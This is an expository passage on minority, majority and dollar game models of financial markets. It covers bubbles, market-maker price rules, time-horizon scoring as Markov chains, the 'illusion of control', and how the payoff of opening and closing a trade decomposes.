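An agent's wealth changes in proportion to a_i(t−1)A(t), because the agent meets the new price move with the position it took in the previous round. Its minority score changes by −a_i(t)A(t). The two changes have opposite signs if the agent keeps its position, so that a_i(t) = a_i(t−1), and the same sign if it reverses its position.

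For example, suppose an agent stays long through five rounds in which the imbalance is −11. Its minority score rises by 55 because it is on the smaller side each round, but with λ = 1000 the unit it holds loses about 5% of its value. The minority score therefore tracks trading profit only for an agent that reverses its position every round.

### A majority that keeps buying

Andersen and Sornette then switched to the dollar payoff and let agents buy or sell another unit in every round, with no limit on cash, holdings or debts. The price always went to infinity or fell to zero within a few tens or hundreds of rounds, for every N, m and S they tried. They attributed this to a "stubborn majority" that keeps making the same choice.

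With 101 agents, two strategies each and λ = 1000, a bubble develops as follows:

1. The price happens to rise m times in a row, so the history consists only of 1s.
2. Another rise leaves this history unchanged, and the agents read the same row of their tables again.
3. Strategies that prescribe buying in that row gain A(t) points per round, and those that prescribe selling lose as many.
4. If the run lasts long enough, every agent with at least one buying strategy for that row uses it. About three quarters of the agents have one, so about 76 buy and 25 sell, and the imbalance is about +51.
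5. The price now rises by about 5% per round and doubles every 14 rounds. Each rise adds to the lead of the buying strategies.

The run can end at step 3 if too many agents still prefer selling strategies, but another eventually starts. A run of falls works the same way and drives the price towards zero.

Nobody in the majority has a reason to leave it. Roszczynska-Kurasinska, Nowak and colleagues (2012), in *Short and Long Term Investor Synchronization Caused by Decoupling*, point out that with unlimited money and stock, everyone buying and everyone selling are both Nash equilibria. If all the others keep buying, the next imbalance is positive whatever one agent does, so that agent earns points only by buying. They compare this to Keynes's "beauty contest", in which entrants win by picking the faces that most others pick.

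Roszczynska-Kurasinska and colleagues also studied how agents start to act alike before the history shows a run. Take a strategy with a memory of two rounds that sells after 01 and buys after the other three histories. If the history is now 01, the next one will be 10 or 11, and the strategy buys after both, so its action two rounds ahead is already certain. They call such a strategy decoupled. If enough agents use strategies that are decoupled in the same direction, their orders outweigh everyone else's, and the direction of that later price move is certain too.

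In 50,000 simulations with 11 agents, Roszczynska-Kurasinska and colleagues found this kind of certainty in 57% of bubbles for m = 3 and 54% for m = 6. For m = 6, decoupled strategies that favoured the coming trend began to outnumber those that opposed it about 20 rounds before the trend started. But they counted any m consecutive moves in one direction as a bubble, which is a weak test for m = 3 because a tossed coin quite often lands the same way three times in a row.

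Jefferies and Johnson found runaway prices in a variant that rewards a strategy for its whole accumulated position instead of its latest order. With 501 agents, the trend began very soon for m = 3 and took longer for m = 10. They considered subtracting the cost of closing a large position from the score, since selling many units pushes the price down. Even with this deduction, they estimated that trends would last about N rounds, or roughly 500 here, because an agent's position grows by only one unit per round.

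### The market maker's account

The agents' gains in a bubble have a counterpart. When they buy 51 more units than they sell, the market maker supplies the difference and owes 51 units. When the price next moves, the agents gain on their net holdings exactly what the market maker loses on its debt. With a starting price of 100 and net purchases of 51 units per round, the account develops as follows:

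| After round | Price | Units the market maker owes | Agents' joint gain = market maker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105.2 | 51 | 0 |
| 2 | 110.7 | 102 | 281 |
| 3 | 116.5 | 153 | 872 |
| 4 | 122.6 | 204 | 1,805 |
| 5 | 129.0 | 255 | 3,114 |

The market maker's loss grows faster than the price because the number of units it owes grows too. The 25 agents who keep selling also owe units, so they lose as well. The joint gain in the table is net of their losses.

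These gains exist only at the current price. Suppose the agents now sell 51 units net in each of the next five rounds. The price retraces its path to 100, and they sell at 122.6, 116.5, 110.7, 105.2 and 100.0. Together they lose about 1,480. The group loses money on any sequence of orders that returns its net holdings to zero, because under this price rule every net purchase fills at the price it has pushed up and every net sale at the price it has pushed down. Jefferies and colleagues also note that the rule protects the market maker from exploitation. Individual agents can still profit by selling early, at the expense of those who sell later.

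Andersen and Sornette compare the runaway phase to the months before the 1929 crash and to the Nasdaq boom of the late 1990s, when investors could borrow more and more against unrealised gains. They expect some limit to end such a phase eventually, often catastrophically, though the simplest version of their game has none.

### One position per agent

Andersen and Sornette next allowed each agent only one position, long or short. A long agent whose strategy says "buy" simply stays long, and it places an order only when it changes its mind. If A(t) now stands for the sum of all positions, Jefferies and Johnson write the net orders in round t as

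D(t) = A(t) − A(t−1)

Under the original price rule, the price then depends only on how many agents are currently long, so it stops rising once everyone is long and nobody is left to buy. With 101 agents, λ = 1000 and a price of 100 when positions balance, the price always stays between about 90 and 111.

Jefferies and Johnson also tested limits between a maximum of one position and no maximum. They gave each of 501 agents enough cash to buy n units at the starting price, and n − 1 units, so that an agent allowed to owe one unit could sell n. As n increased, the recent history consisted entirely of rises or entirely of falls in a larger share of rounds. The length of a trend therefore depends on how long agents have the cash or units to keep trading in the same direction.

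### A market maker that protects its inventory

Andersen and Sornette combined the position limit with a different price rule, which Jefferies and colleagues had proposed:

ln p(t+1) − ln p(t) = [D(t) − I(t)]/λ

I(t) is the market maker's inventory before the round, which is negative if the market maker owes units. The market maker lowers the price to attract buyers when it owns units and raises the price to attract sellers when it owes them.

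This rule doesn't stop a bubble if agents can keep buying. With net purchases of 51 per round, the market maker owes 51 units after the first round and 102 after the second, so the log price rises by 51/λ, then 102/λ, then 153/λ. Trend followers respond to the higher price by buying more. Andersen and Sornette found that without position limits, the price ran away under this rule too.

The rule also gives agents a way to turn their gains into cash. Suppose they jointly buy 50 units, wait three rounds and sell them again:

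| Round | Net orders D | Inventory I before the round | Price, original rule | Price, inventory rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +50 | 0 | 105.1 | 105.1 |
| 2 | 0 | −50 | 105.1 | 110.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −50 | 105.1 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 0 | −50 | 105.1 | 122.1 |
| 5 | −50 | −50 | 100.0 | 122.1 |

Under the original rule the agents lose about 256. Under the inventory rule they gain about 851, because the market maker keeps raising the price while it waits for sellers, then buys the units back at the peak price. Jefferies and colleagues found that their simulated agents learned to exploit this very quickly, so they added a spread, a gap between the buying and selling price, which widened whenever the market maker was losing money.

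The position limit weakens the feedback in two ways. First, the majority's holdings stop growing, so the market maker never owes more than N units. Second, agents who are long place no new orders, so they no longer push up the price directly. If strategies earn points only from the imbalance of new orders, as in Jefferies and Johnson's version, a majority that holds its position also stops generating points for its own strategies. As Andersen and Sornette explain, such a majority can now move the price only through the market maker's reaction to its own inventory.

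### Who wins at each memory length

With both limits in place and agents that remembered 8 or 10 rounds, Andersen and Sornette obtained prices that resembled real ones. Returns were correlated only over short times, large moves were fairly common, and volatile periods lasted. The market maker's wealth rose almost without interruption. Andersen and Sornette compare the market maker to a casino that profits from its customers' lack of coordination.

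Andersen and Sornette ran 100 simulations for each memory length m, with 101 agents and five strategies per agent, to see when the agents could win. They counted a simulation as a win for the market maker if its wealth was positive at the end. The agents always won at m = 1, and the market maker always won at m = 11. They repeated the experiment with runs of 100 to 6,400 rounds, and the transition appeared to become sharp near m = 9 as the runs grew longer.

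Their explanation is that agents with short memories can agree easily. At m = 1 there are only two histories, and a single rise produces the one that sustains a bubble. With five strategies each, about 98 of the 101 agents have at least one that buys after a rise. At m = 11 the price has to rise 11 times in a row before the history stops changing. Until then, the agents keep moving to new rows of their strategy tables, where their strategies disagree. Andersen and Sornette call this the "curse of intelligence" because agents who use more information do worse as a group.

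The number of strategies in the population probably matters as much as memory. At m = 9 there are 512 histories, and the 101 agents hold 505 strategies in total. Soumare, Andersen and colleagues (2013), in *A theoretical framework for trading experiments*, proposed almost the same ratio of histories to strategies, (2^m + 1)/(N × S), as a guide to when speculation takes over. They added a strategy that buys when the price is below a fundamental value set by the expected dividend and sells when it is above. Then they counted how often the price moved in the same direction m times in a row and how often it stayed within a range around the fundamental value.

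Speculation became more common with more agents, more strategies or a shorter memory. Dividend size and liquidity made little difference. Games with 101 agents and two strategies each behaved much like games with 11 agents and 18 strategies each, which have nearly the same total number of strategies. Soumare and colleagues also counted short runs as speculation, so their results are better evidence of when trends start than of how long they last.

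The agents' victory at short memories depends on the inventory rule. Jefferies and Johnson calculated the market maker's gain per round in the game with one position per agent. For small price moves, and relative to the price, it is approximately

−A(t−1)A(t)/λ

under the inventory rule. The market maker therefore loses if the majority stays on the same side and gains if it keeps changing sides. The product A(t−1)A(t) is also the total dollar payoff of the group when A is the sum of all actions, so the market maker's loss matches what the agents would earn under that payoff.

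Under the original price rule, which has no inventory adjustment, the same calculation gives A(t−1)[A(t−1) − A(t)]/λ. Its long-run average is half the mean of [A(t) − A(t−1)]², divided by λ, which cannot be negative. Agents limited to one position therefore could not beat the market maker in the long run, whatever their memory length and however persistent their majority.

Andersen and Sornette expected the same qualitative results if the market maker used a spread or changed the liquidity instead. It is plausible that a stubborn majority would still exist, but less plausible that the same party would pay, because the spread that Jefferies and colleagues used passes the market maker's losses back to the agents and keeps the market maker's average wealth near zero.

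Jefferies and Johnson also doubt whether the realistic prices count in the model's favour. Each agent can hold only one position, which already limits the market maker's inventory, so the market maker has little reason to adopt a rule that agents can exploit. The model also produces realistic prices only when agents have long memories, and few of them then act together. In real markets, large groups often rush to buy or sell at once.

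### Lasting differences between agents

Even when the market maker won against the group, some agents made money steadily. Andersen and Sornette plotted each agent's average return against its risk, measured by the variance of its wealth changes. The agents with the highest average returns had some of the lowest risks, whereas in standard portfolio theory investors must accept more risk to get a higher return.

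The low risk follows from the rule that every agent is always long or short by one unit. In each round, all agents therefore gain or lose the same amount, so an agent's risk equals the average squared price move minus the square of its own average return. Consistent winners and consistent losers both have low risk, while agents who are right about half the time have the highest.

The differences in average return have a separate cause, which is the initial draw of strategies. In standard economic theory, other traders would copy a strategy that earns more at less risk until its advantage disappeared. Agents in the dollar game keep the same strategies permanently, so the advantage can last.

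### What the delay changes

The dollar game is hard to distinguish from the majority game as long as a trend lasts. Ferreira and Marsili simulated both with a memory of five rounds, two strategies per agent and no limit on positions. In both games, nearly all agents froze on one strategy, play returned to a small set of histories, and the outcomes were predictable.

The majority-game and dollar-game payoffs differ when the trend reverses. Suppose the imbalance is +51 in rounds 1 to 5 and −51 in round 6. An agent that buys for the first time in round 5 gains 51 points in the majority game, because it joined the larger side. In the dollar game, the same order loses 51 points in round 6. An agent that has bought since round 1 also loses 51 points there on its fifth order, but it earned 204 on its first four, so it keeps a profit of 153.

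Nothing in the basic dollar game makes such a reversal likely. In *Bubbles, crashes and intermittency in agent based market models*, Giardina and Bouchaud studied a market where reversals happen regularly. They used the same delayed payoff, adjusted for interest, but gave agents limited cash and the option of not trading. Their market has no market maker, so if buyers want more shares than sellers offer, each buyer receives only part of its order.

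Bubbles still form when orders have a weak enough effect on the price. Agents with a strategy that buys after a run of rises keep buying, and most of the others stop trading because all their active strategies have negative scores. With hardly any sellers left, the price climbs almost without trades. As it climbs, the buyers can buy fewer shares with their cash, so the price's growth rate falls towards the interest rate.

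Giardina and Bouchaud also let agents act as fundamentalists at random, more often when past returns have been unusually high. Once the rise has slowed, a chance cluster of their sales is enough to make the price fall. The fall changes the history, and about half of the active agents have strategies that respond to the new history by selling. These agents own many shares after the long rise, while the remaining buyers have little cash, so the price crashes. In simulations without fundamentalists, the bubbles never ended.

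Agents who sell near the top profit at the expense of other agents, since shares trade only among them. Over very long runs, the agents who buy during bubbles do worse than the rest. Eventually they have too little money left to sustain another bubble, and the cycle of bubbles and crashes dies out.

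## What changes when scores cover only a recent window

The virtual scores described so far include every round since the start of the game, so an old success counts as much as a new one. Traders usually care more about how a method has done lately. In *Dynamics of the Time Horizon Minority Game*, Hart, Jefferies and Johnson therefore let agents add up a strategy's points over only the last τ rounds, where τ is the window length. After each round, the newest result enters the sum and the oldest drops out. Satinover and Sornette later applied the same rule to the majority and dollar games.

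A strategy that gains or loses one point per round now has a score between −τ and +τ, so it can't build up a lead that takes thousands of rounds to undo. If the window is short, the games also become simple enough to solve exactly.

### The game as a Markov chain

An agent chooses its action using the current history and the scores of its strategies. Suppose m = 2 and τ = 1. The current history is the last two outcomes. The scores depend on which side won the latest round and on the history the strategies faced in that round, which is the two outcomes before it. The last three outcomes therefore contain everything the agents need. For a longer window, they need the outcomes of the τ scored rounds and the m outcomes before them. Given these m + τ outcomes, only the coin tosses that break ties are random.

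This makes the game a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. Each state is a string of m + τ binary outcomes, so there are 2^(m+τ) states. Each round removes the oldest outcome and adds a new one, so a state has at most two successors.

The argument works only for sign payoffs, because linear scores also depend on the size of past imbalances, which the bits don't record. In the dollar game, a strategy's latest score depends on the action it prescribed one round earlier, so the state must include one more past outcome. For m = 2 and τ = 1, this gives 16 states instead of 8.

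Satinover and Sornette (2007), in *"Illusion of control" in Time-Horizon Minority and Parrondo Games*, print a complete draw of strategies for 31 agents with two strategies each. Applying the rules of the minority game to this population gives the following chain, where 1 again stands for more buyers:

| Last three outcomes | Buyers minus sellers, before coin tosses | Agents who toss a coin | Next state | Share of rounds (rounded) |
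|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | +13 | 0 | 001 | 21% |
| 001 | −4 | 7 | 010 (94%) or 011 (6%) | 25% |
| 010 | −8 | 5 | 100 | 24% |
| 011 | +10 | 7 | 111 | 2% |
| 100 | −3 | 8 | 000 (86%) or 001 (14%) | 25% |
| 101 | 0 | 7 | 010 or 011 (50% each) | 0% |
| 110 | −7 | 6 | 100 | 2% |
| 111 | −7 | 0 | 110 | 2% |

In state 000, sellers have outnumbered buyers three times in a row. Buying won the last round, so every strategy that buys after 00 has a score of +1. The history is now 00 again, so every agent that holds one of these strategies buys. There are 22 buyers and 9 sellers, so the buyers lose and the next state is 001. State 111 works the same way with the sides reversed. In the other six states, the agents scored their strategies on one row of the table and now use another to choose their action, so the size and direction of the imbalance depend on which strategies they drew.

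The transition probabilities determine what share of the time the game spends in each state in the long run, and these shares are enough to calculate any average. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, agents earn −0.22 points per round and their strategies −0.06. Satinover and Sornette report the same two values from their formula and from simulation. Their formula for the agents ignores the imbalance that coin tosses add. Including it changes the result only from −0.220 to −0.225 here, but it would matter more in a population where most agents toss coins.

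The method soon becomes impractical, because the number of states doubles with each additional round in the window. With m = 2 and τ = 100 there are about 5 × 10^30 states. Results for long windows therefore come from simulations.

### Window length and volatility

Hart and colleagues calculated the volatility from the chain for 101 agents with m = 2 and windows of one to nine rounds, and it almost exactly matched the simulated volatility. They also simulated longer windows for m = 3. With real histories, the volatility rose and fell as the window grew, and the pattern repeated each time the window lengthened by 2·2^m rounds, which is 16 rounds for m = 3.

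At short memories, the minority game follows a cycle in which each history appears twice and each side wins once after it. Volatility peaked when the scoring window, τ, was one round shorter than a whole number of these 16-round cycles, at τ = 15, 31, 47 and so on.

The peaks arise because each strategy's payoffs over a full cycle sum to zero. If the window leaves out one round of the cycle, each strategy's score is therefore the opposite of what it earned in that round. The omitted round had the same history as the present one, so the strategies with a score of +1 are those that prescribe the action that lost in that round. About three quarters of the agents hold at least one of these strategies and use it, so the same action loses again.

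From then on, no agent has to toss a coin, because strategies with equal scores prescribe the same action. The outcomes repeat every τ + 1 rounds, and each round has a large imbalance, whereas in the ordinary game large imbalances alternate with nearly even splits. In one simulation with m = 3 and τ = 1,599, the game behaved like the ordinary one until the window was full, then settled into this pattern within about 40 rounds.

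Random histories don't follow the cycle, and according to Satinover and Sornette, volatility doesn't vary periodically with the window length when agents use them. A random string is therefore a poor substitute for the real history in these games, even for short memories, where the two once seemed interchangeable.

### How long a window must be to recover the ordinary game

A game with a recent window behaves like the ordinary game if the window is at least as long as the ordinary game needs to settle. Satinover and Sornette give a rule of thumb of 200·2^m rounds, which is long enough for agents to see each of the 2^m histories about 200 times.

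Agents need many repetitions to identify their better strategy because its advantage can be small compared with luck. If a strategy is better by d points per round on average, its expected lead after T rounds is dT, while chance typically moves the lead by an amount proportional to √T. The expected lead therefore reliably exceeds the effect of chance only when T is large. With a shorter window, luck keeps changing the ranking, so agents that would freeze on their better strategy in the ordinary game continue to switch.

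| Memory m | Rounds needed, 200·2^m | Time at one round per trading day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | about 3 years |
| 4 | 3,200 | about 13 years |
| 10 | 204,800 | about 820 years |

The game takes much longer still near the critical point. For 31 agents the critical memory is about 3.4, so m = 4 is close to it, and Satinover and Sornette put the requirement at m = 4 at 80,000 rounds (320 years of daily prices) or more, instead of 3,200.

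Satinover and Sornette conclude that games with windows of 100 or 1,000 rounds describe investors better than the ordinary game does, because no market stays the same for centuries. This argument is convincing for people who trade on daily prices, but weaker for programs that trade every second, since 204,800 one-second rounds take less than nine trading days. Satinover and Sornette make an exception for studies that use every trade.

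### Agents compared with their own strategies

An optimising agent plays whichever strategy has the best recent record. If that helps, agents should earn more than their strategies do on average. Satinover and Sornette tested this in all three games by comparing the average real gain of the agents with the average virtual gain of all the strategies they held, whether played or not. The agents' gains in the earlier example (N = 31, S = 2, m = 2 and τ = 1) compare with those of their strategies as follows, in points per round:

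| Game | Agents | Strategies | Agents minus strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | −0.21 | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| Majority | +0.43 | +0.08 | +0.35 |
| Dollar | +0.39 | +0.06 | +0.33 |

Agents in the minority game thus did worse than the average of the strategies they chose from. Satinover and Sornette call this an "illusion of control", a phrase the psychologist Ellen Langer used for people's tendency to credit skill for results that depend partly on luck. They call the agents' control genuine in the other two games.

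Coin tossing is another benchmark. An agent that tosses a coin wins as often as it loses, except when the other 30 agents split 15 to 15 and it loses whichever side it joins. If everyone tosses coins, an even split among the other 30 has probability C(30,15)/2^30 ≈ 0.144, so each agent earns −0.144 per round on average. The optimising agents in the minority game do worse than that. Their strategies seem to do better than coin tossing, but the agents could not all earn −0.06 by ignoring the scores, since they would earn about −0.144 if they all chose at random.

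The eight states explain most of the difference between the games. In the majority game, selling won the previous time state 000 occurred, so about three quarters of the agents sell again. The state repeats forever, and the average agent gains about 0.5 points per round. The dollar game gets stuck the same way after one more equal outcome. In the minority game, the same kind of crowd forms in states 000 and 111, but it loses, which ends the run of equal outcomes. If each side were equally likely to win in the other six states, the game would spend one seventh of its rounds in 000 and 111 combined. The average loss would then be about 0.5/7 + 0.144 × 6/7 ≈ 0.20, close to the value in the table.

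Satinover and Sornette then averaged 50 random draws for each memory length m, once with τ = 1 and once with τ = 1,000. In the minority game, the strategies did better than the agents at every m for both values of τ. The critical point was clearly visible only at τ = 1,000 and did not appear at τ = 1. In the majority and dollar games, the agents did better than their strategies at every m. As m grew, the average results for agents and strategies both approached zero in the dollar game. In the majority game they approached positive values, and the agents' value was higher.

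The length of the simulations may affect how quickly these gains shrink as m grows. With τ = 1, the majority game gets stuck after m + 1 equal outcomes in a row, for any m. When m = 10, coin tosses take about 2,000 rounds on average to produce 11 equal outcomes in a row, so a shorter simulation would usually end before the agents start earning large gains.

The minority result has one exception. If scores cover every round and measurement begins after the ordinary game has settled, the agents slightly outperform their strategies near the critical point. Satinover and Sornette's preprint limits this exception to the critical point in one passage, but in another extends it to the critical point and all longer memory lengths.

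The behaviour of frozen agents supports the narrower version. A frozen agent earns as much as its better strategy, and therefore more than the average of its two strategies. An agent that keeps switching earns less than the virtual gain of either strategy. The share of frozen agents falls from about two thirds just above the critical point to 8% at α = 4, so at long memories the switching agents should again pull the agents' average gain below the strategies' average.

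How much an agent loses also depends on how different its strategies are. Satinover and Sornette found that agents with two similar strategies earned more than agents with two very different ones for all windows too short for the game to settle, even with m = 6 and τ = 2,570. In the settled ordinary game, the relation reverses above the critical point. Agents there have had time to identify their better strategy, and choosing it gains them more when the two strategies differ more.

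### Agents that play their worst strategy

Agents might do better by playing the strategy with the worst recent score if playing the one with the best hurts them. Satinover and Sornette made 3 of 31 agents play their lowest-scoring strategy, while the other 28 kept playing their highest-scoring one.

| Game | Agents that play their worst strategy |
|---|---|
| Minority, m below 4 | Do better than the others |
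| Minority, m = 4 or more | Do worse, by an amount that shrinks towards zero |
| Majority | Do worse at every m, by an amount that shrinks towards zero |
| Dollar | Do worse at every m, by an amount that shrinks towards zero |

Only the signs of these differences are reliable. The text gives the window as 100 rounds in one place and 400 in another, with results averaged over 100 runs, but the graph's caption gives a window of 400 and 200 runs. The graph's vertical axis also extends to −4, although two agents that gain or lose one point per round can't differ by more than 2.

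In the crowded minority game, few other agents use a strategy with a bad recent record, so it is likely to put its user on the smaller side. In a short simulation with the population from the eight-state table, the three agents made a profit on average, which is rare in this game. They also raised the whole population's average from −0.26 to −0.14 points per round, because they offset part of the crowd. The advantage exists only when few agents use the rule. Satinover and Sornette found it when these agents made up at most about 15% of the population.

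The three agents use the strategy with the lowest minority score, which is the one a majority player would choose, because majority scores are minority scores with the sign reversed. They therefore behave as trend followers among a larger number of contrarians, and they tend to end up on the smaller side, as in the market with 30 majority players and 71 minority players. They count this as a win, although a majority player would count it as a loss.

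Satinover and Sornette nevertheless reject the comparison because the reverse experiment fails. They argue that if inverting the choice simply turned one game into the other, agents that choose their worst strategy in a majority game should also do well, but they do not. The two experiments differ in the effect of the other 28 agents, whose behaviour makes a recently winning strategy lose in a crowded minority game but win again in a majority game.

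### Persistence in the three games

The value of a past record therefore depends on whether outcomes tend to repeat. Satinover and Sornette measure this by taking a history, such as 01, and checking whether the same outcome follows it as the last time it appeared. Persistence is the share of cases in which the outcome is the same. Coin tosses would give a persistence of 1/2, and a lower figure means that outcomes tend to reverse.

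Their second definition, the share of strings that end in 00 or 11, is not equivalent to the first, although they present it as if it were. In the series 010101…, 0 and 1 alternate, so the outcome after each history never changes and the persistence is 1 by the first definition but 0 by the second. The reported values presumably follow the first definition, because they vary with the length of the history and the second measure doesn't.

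For 31 agents, two strategies each and a window of 100 rounds, the three games differ clearly when the length of the history in the measurement equals the agents' memory:

| Game | Persistence as m grows from 2 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Minority | Below 1/2 for m below 4, above it from m = 4, then falls back towards 1/2 |
| Majority | Always above 1/2, falls towards 1/2 |
| Dollar | Always above 1/2 but lower than in the majority game, falls towards 1/2 |

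In the minority game, the persistence crosses 1/2 at about the value of the memory m where playing the worst strategy stops helping. Below that point, a strategy that did well after a history will probably do badly the next time that history occurs. In the majority and dollar games, it will probably do well again, so playing the best strategy helps. When m is large, outcomes resemble coin tosses in all three games, and it hardly matters which strategy an agent uses.

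Persistence doesn't explain everything, however. In the minority game, persistence is above 1/2 when m is 4 or more, so a good record should be slightly useful, and the agents that follow the best record do beat those that follow the worst. But with τ = 100 the agents still earn less than the average of their strategies, so something other than crowding must make the strategies look better than the agents.

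### How much of the gap is own impact

The likely cause is the agents' own impact on the outcome. In a minority game, agents that ignore this impact give their unused strategies too much credit. The average over all strategies includes that credit, but the agents' real gains don't.

Suppose that 31 agents choose between their two strategies at random. In the minority game, each agent earns −0.144, and so does the strategy it is using. The unused strategy agrees with the agent's action half the time and opposes it half the time, so it earns zero on average. The mean of the two strategies is therefore −0.072, half the agents' loss, even though no agent used past performance to choose.

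| Game, if agents choose at random | Agents | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | −0.144 | −0.072 |
| Majority | +0.144 | +0.072 |
| Dollar | 0 | 0 |

These values apply when m is large, because agents then choose almost at random. They match the limits that Satinover and Sornette describe for the majority and dollar games. They also imply that at long memories, both the gap in the minority game and the apparent success in the majority game come entirely from the agents' own impact and are not evidence about optimisation.

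At short memories the result is different. With sign payoffs, one agent's switch can change the outcome only if the two sides differ by one. In the population from the eight-state table, this happens in about 14% of rounds, compared with 28% when everyone tosses coins. Giving each unused strategy the payoff it would have earned in those rounds lowers the strategies' average from −0.064 to about −0.094. The agents earn −0.225, which is 0.16 below the strategies' original average, so own impact explains about a fifth of the gap in this example and the crowd explains the rest. On average, an agent in this population would have done better by tossing a coin between its two strategies than by playing the one with the better record, if we ignore how its different actions would have changed later histories.

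This correction does not apply to the dollar game because it scores the previous round's action, so the 0.33-point difference between agents and strategies is a real benefit of following the best record. However, the agents' joint gains must come from someone outside the group, such as the market maker.

Satinover and Sornette address this problem in their 2007 paper by adding agents with only one strategy, or equivalently two identical ones. Such an agent has no unused strategy, so its gains always include its own impact. In the minority game, these agents earned less than the average virtual strategy, which confirms that own impact matters. They still earned more than the optimising agents, by about 0.0018 to 0.0024 in ten populations of different composition, with m = 2, τ = 1 and 2,500 random draws.

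The published difference of 0.002 can hardly be in the same units as the gap of 0.16. If it were, it would be only a little over 1% of the gap, so own impact would explain almost all of the illusion and this would be a very weak answer. In the population from the eight-state table, nine agents happen to hold two identical strategies. They earn about −0.03 points per round on average, while the other 22 earn −0.30. That difference is more than a hundred times as large as the published one.

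That result comes from only one draw of strategies, but a general argument supports it. A randomly drawn strategy is as likely as its opposite. One of the two wins in every round, unless the other 30 agents split evenly, in which case both lose. The average loss of an agent with one fixed strategy is therefore roughly the probability of an even split, which is 0.144 when everyone tosses coins and lower when agents move in crowds. Optimising agents lose about 0.21, so the difference should be at least 0.07. The published values would make sense if Satinover and Sornette had divided the total difference by an extra factor of about 100, but the paper doesn't mention one. Their conclusion that agents with one strategy do better seems right, but the effect is probably much larger than they reported.

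Satinover and Sornette simulated 31 agents that correct for their own impact, each with two strategies. With windows of 1 or 10 rounds, the agents still earned less than the average of their strategies, but with windows of 100 rounds or more they earned more. This suggests that removing the bias from the scores doesn't make them reliable when they cover so few rounds.

As a supporting result, they report that a single optimising agent does worse than a population of agents who toss fair coins. This can't be right as a long-run average, because against such opponents every action has the same expected payoff, whatever happened in earlier rounds. With 30 coin tossers, the optimising agent should earn −0.144 per round, the same as each coin tosser. The illusion of control requires other agents who respond to the same signal in similar ways.

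A good recent record can be a poor guide even without the minority game's competition, if a player's choices change the odds it will face next. Satinover and Sornette's *Illusion of Control in a Brownian Game* gives an example with a single player, who chooses between two games of chance in each round. One is a coin toss that the player wins with probability 0.495. The odds of the other depend on whether the player won or lost the last two rounds, and a player who always chooses it wins with probability 0.494. Switching between the two at random raises the probability to 0.501, because the coin tosses make two wins or two losses in a row more common, and the other game has good odds after either. This is known as the Parrondo effect. Always choosing the game that would have won the last round lowers the probability to 0.496, and always choosing the one that would have lost raises it to 0.507.

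## What a trade pays when it is opened and later closed

A trader who buys a share gains or loses only when the price moves again, so the payoff depends on at least two prices. But the minority and majority games score each order against the price move of a single round. In the early 2000s, physicists disagreed about whether either game could still describe a market.

*Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* reviews a simple argument for modelling traders with the minority game. Traders cannot all profit from one another, so trading costs make them lose on average, as minority players do. Andersen and Sornette see a "fundamental misconception" in this use of the game, because a trader who wants to sell at a peak has to forecast two price moves instead of one.

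### How expectations select a payoff

Marsili showed that an agent can start from a profit that depends on two prices and still arrive at the minority or majority payoff. An order in round t earns the dollar payoff a_i(t)A(t+1), but right after round t the agent knows only A(t). Suppose it expects the next imbalance to be

A(t+1) = −φA(t)

The agent's expected profit is then −φa_i(t)A(t). If φ is positive, the agent expects the next price change to reverse the present one, and its expected profit is proportional to the minority payoff. If φ is negative, it expects the price change to continue, and the profit is proportional to the majority payoff instead.

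*Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* gives a version with explicit prices and no market maker. Each buyer spends €1, each seller offers an amount worth €1 at the old price, and the price adjusts until supply equals demand. With 56 buyers, 45 sellers and an old price of 100, the new price is 100 × 56/45 ≈ 124.4. An agent that expects half of this rise to reverse forecasts a price of 112.2. By that forecast, each buyer loses about 10 cents and each seller gains about 12, so the sellers, who are in the minority, win. An agent that expects a further rise of half the size forecasts 136.7, and by that forecast each buyer gains about 10 cents and each seller loses about 12.

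Such an expectation can last only if prices keep confirming it. Ferreira and Marsili write this condition as

φ ≈ −(average of A(t)A(t+1)) / (average of A(t)²)

The minority payoff therefore suits a market in which successive price changes tend to have opposite signs. Baek, Lee and Jeong (2010), in *Market behavior and performance of different strategy evaluation schemes*, likewise found that for agents too small to affect the price, minority scoring suited zigzagging prices, while majority scoring did well in long trends.

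The derivation explains why a trader might use either payoff, but not what a trade earns. The expectation is a substitute for A(t+1), which every agent learns one round later, so an agent that waited could score its strategies with the real value, as dollar players do. In *Induced Minority Dynamics in a Stock Market Model*, Li and Savit make the related criticism that Marsili's agents value a strategy for agreeing with their beliefs about the market, whether or not it increases the value of their portfolio.

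### Entry, holding and exit

To find out what a trade earns, Challet and Galla follow it from start to finish. A trader sees the price p(t), decides to take the action a, and gets the price p(t+1). Later the trader sees the price p(u), decides to close the position with the opposite action −a, and gets p(u+1). If p is the logarithm of the price and λ = 1, each round's imbalance is also the price change, and the profit is

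a[p(u+1) − p(t+1)] = −aA(t) + a[p(u) − p(t)] − (−a)A(u)

The entry term, −aA(t), is the minority payoff of the opening order, and the exit term, −(−a)A(u), is the minority payoff of the closing order. Each is positive if the order fills at a better price than the trader saw when placing it. The holding term, a[p(u) − p(t)], is the gain from the price change between the decision to open and the decision to close. Challet and Galla describe it as a delayed majority payoff, because a buyer gains on this term if others keep buying.

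Suppose a trader buys in round 1, when the imbalance is +9. The imbalance is −7 in the round in which the trader sells, and +3 in every round in between. The trader could sell in the next round or wait until round 22:

| Part of the trade | Sale in round 2 | Sale in round 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | −9 | −9 |
| Holding | +9 | +69 |
| Exit | −7 | −7 |
| Profit | −7 | +53 |

With λ = 1000, the shorter trade loses about 0.7% and the longer one gains about 5.4%. The entry and exit terms together outweigh the holding term only in the shorter trade. Without a trend, the holding term grows more slowly, typically with the square root of the holding time. The entry and exit terms don't grow with the holding time, so they still matter less in longer trades.

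Challet refines this account by counting time in orders instead of rounds. Even a fast trader needs time to react and send an order, and other orders reach the market first. More of them arrive during a one-second delay when the market is busy. The entry and exit terms therefore depend on the trader's speed and on market activity, and the trader faces a different group of competitors in each trade.

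The same market can resemble a minority game for one participant and a delayed majority game for another. Market makers trade constantly and try to keep their inventory small, which pushes prices back towards their earlier level. Challet considers this consistent with the minority game. A trader who names a price and waits, instead of accepting the best available one, also plays a minority game, because the order fills only if enough others want the opposite trade.

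Challet's printed formula contains a slip. Its holding term starts when the opening order fills instead of when the trader decides to place it, so the entry term subtracts a price move that the holding term doesn't include. Challet and Galla's version is correct.

### What each side gets right

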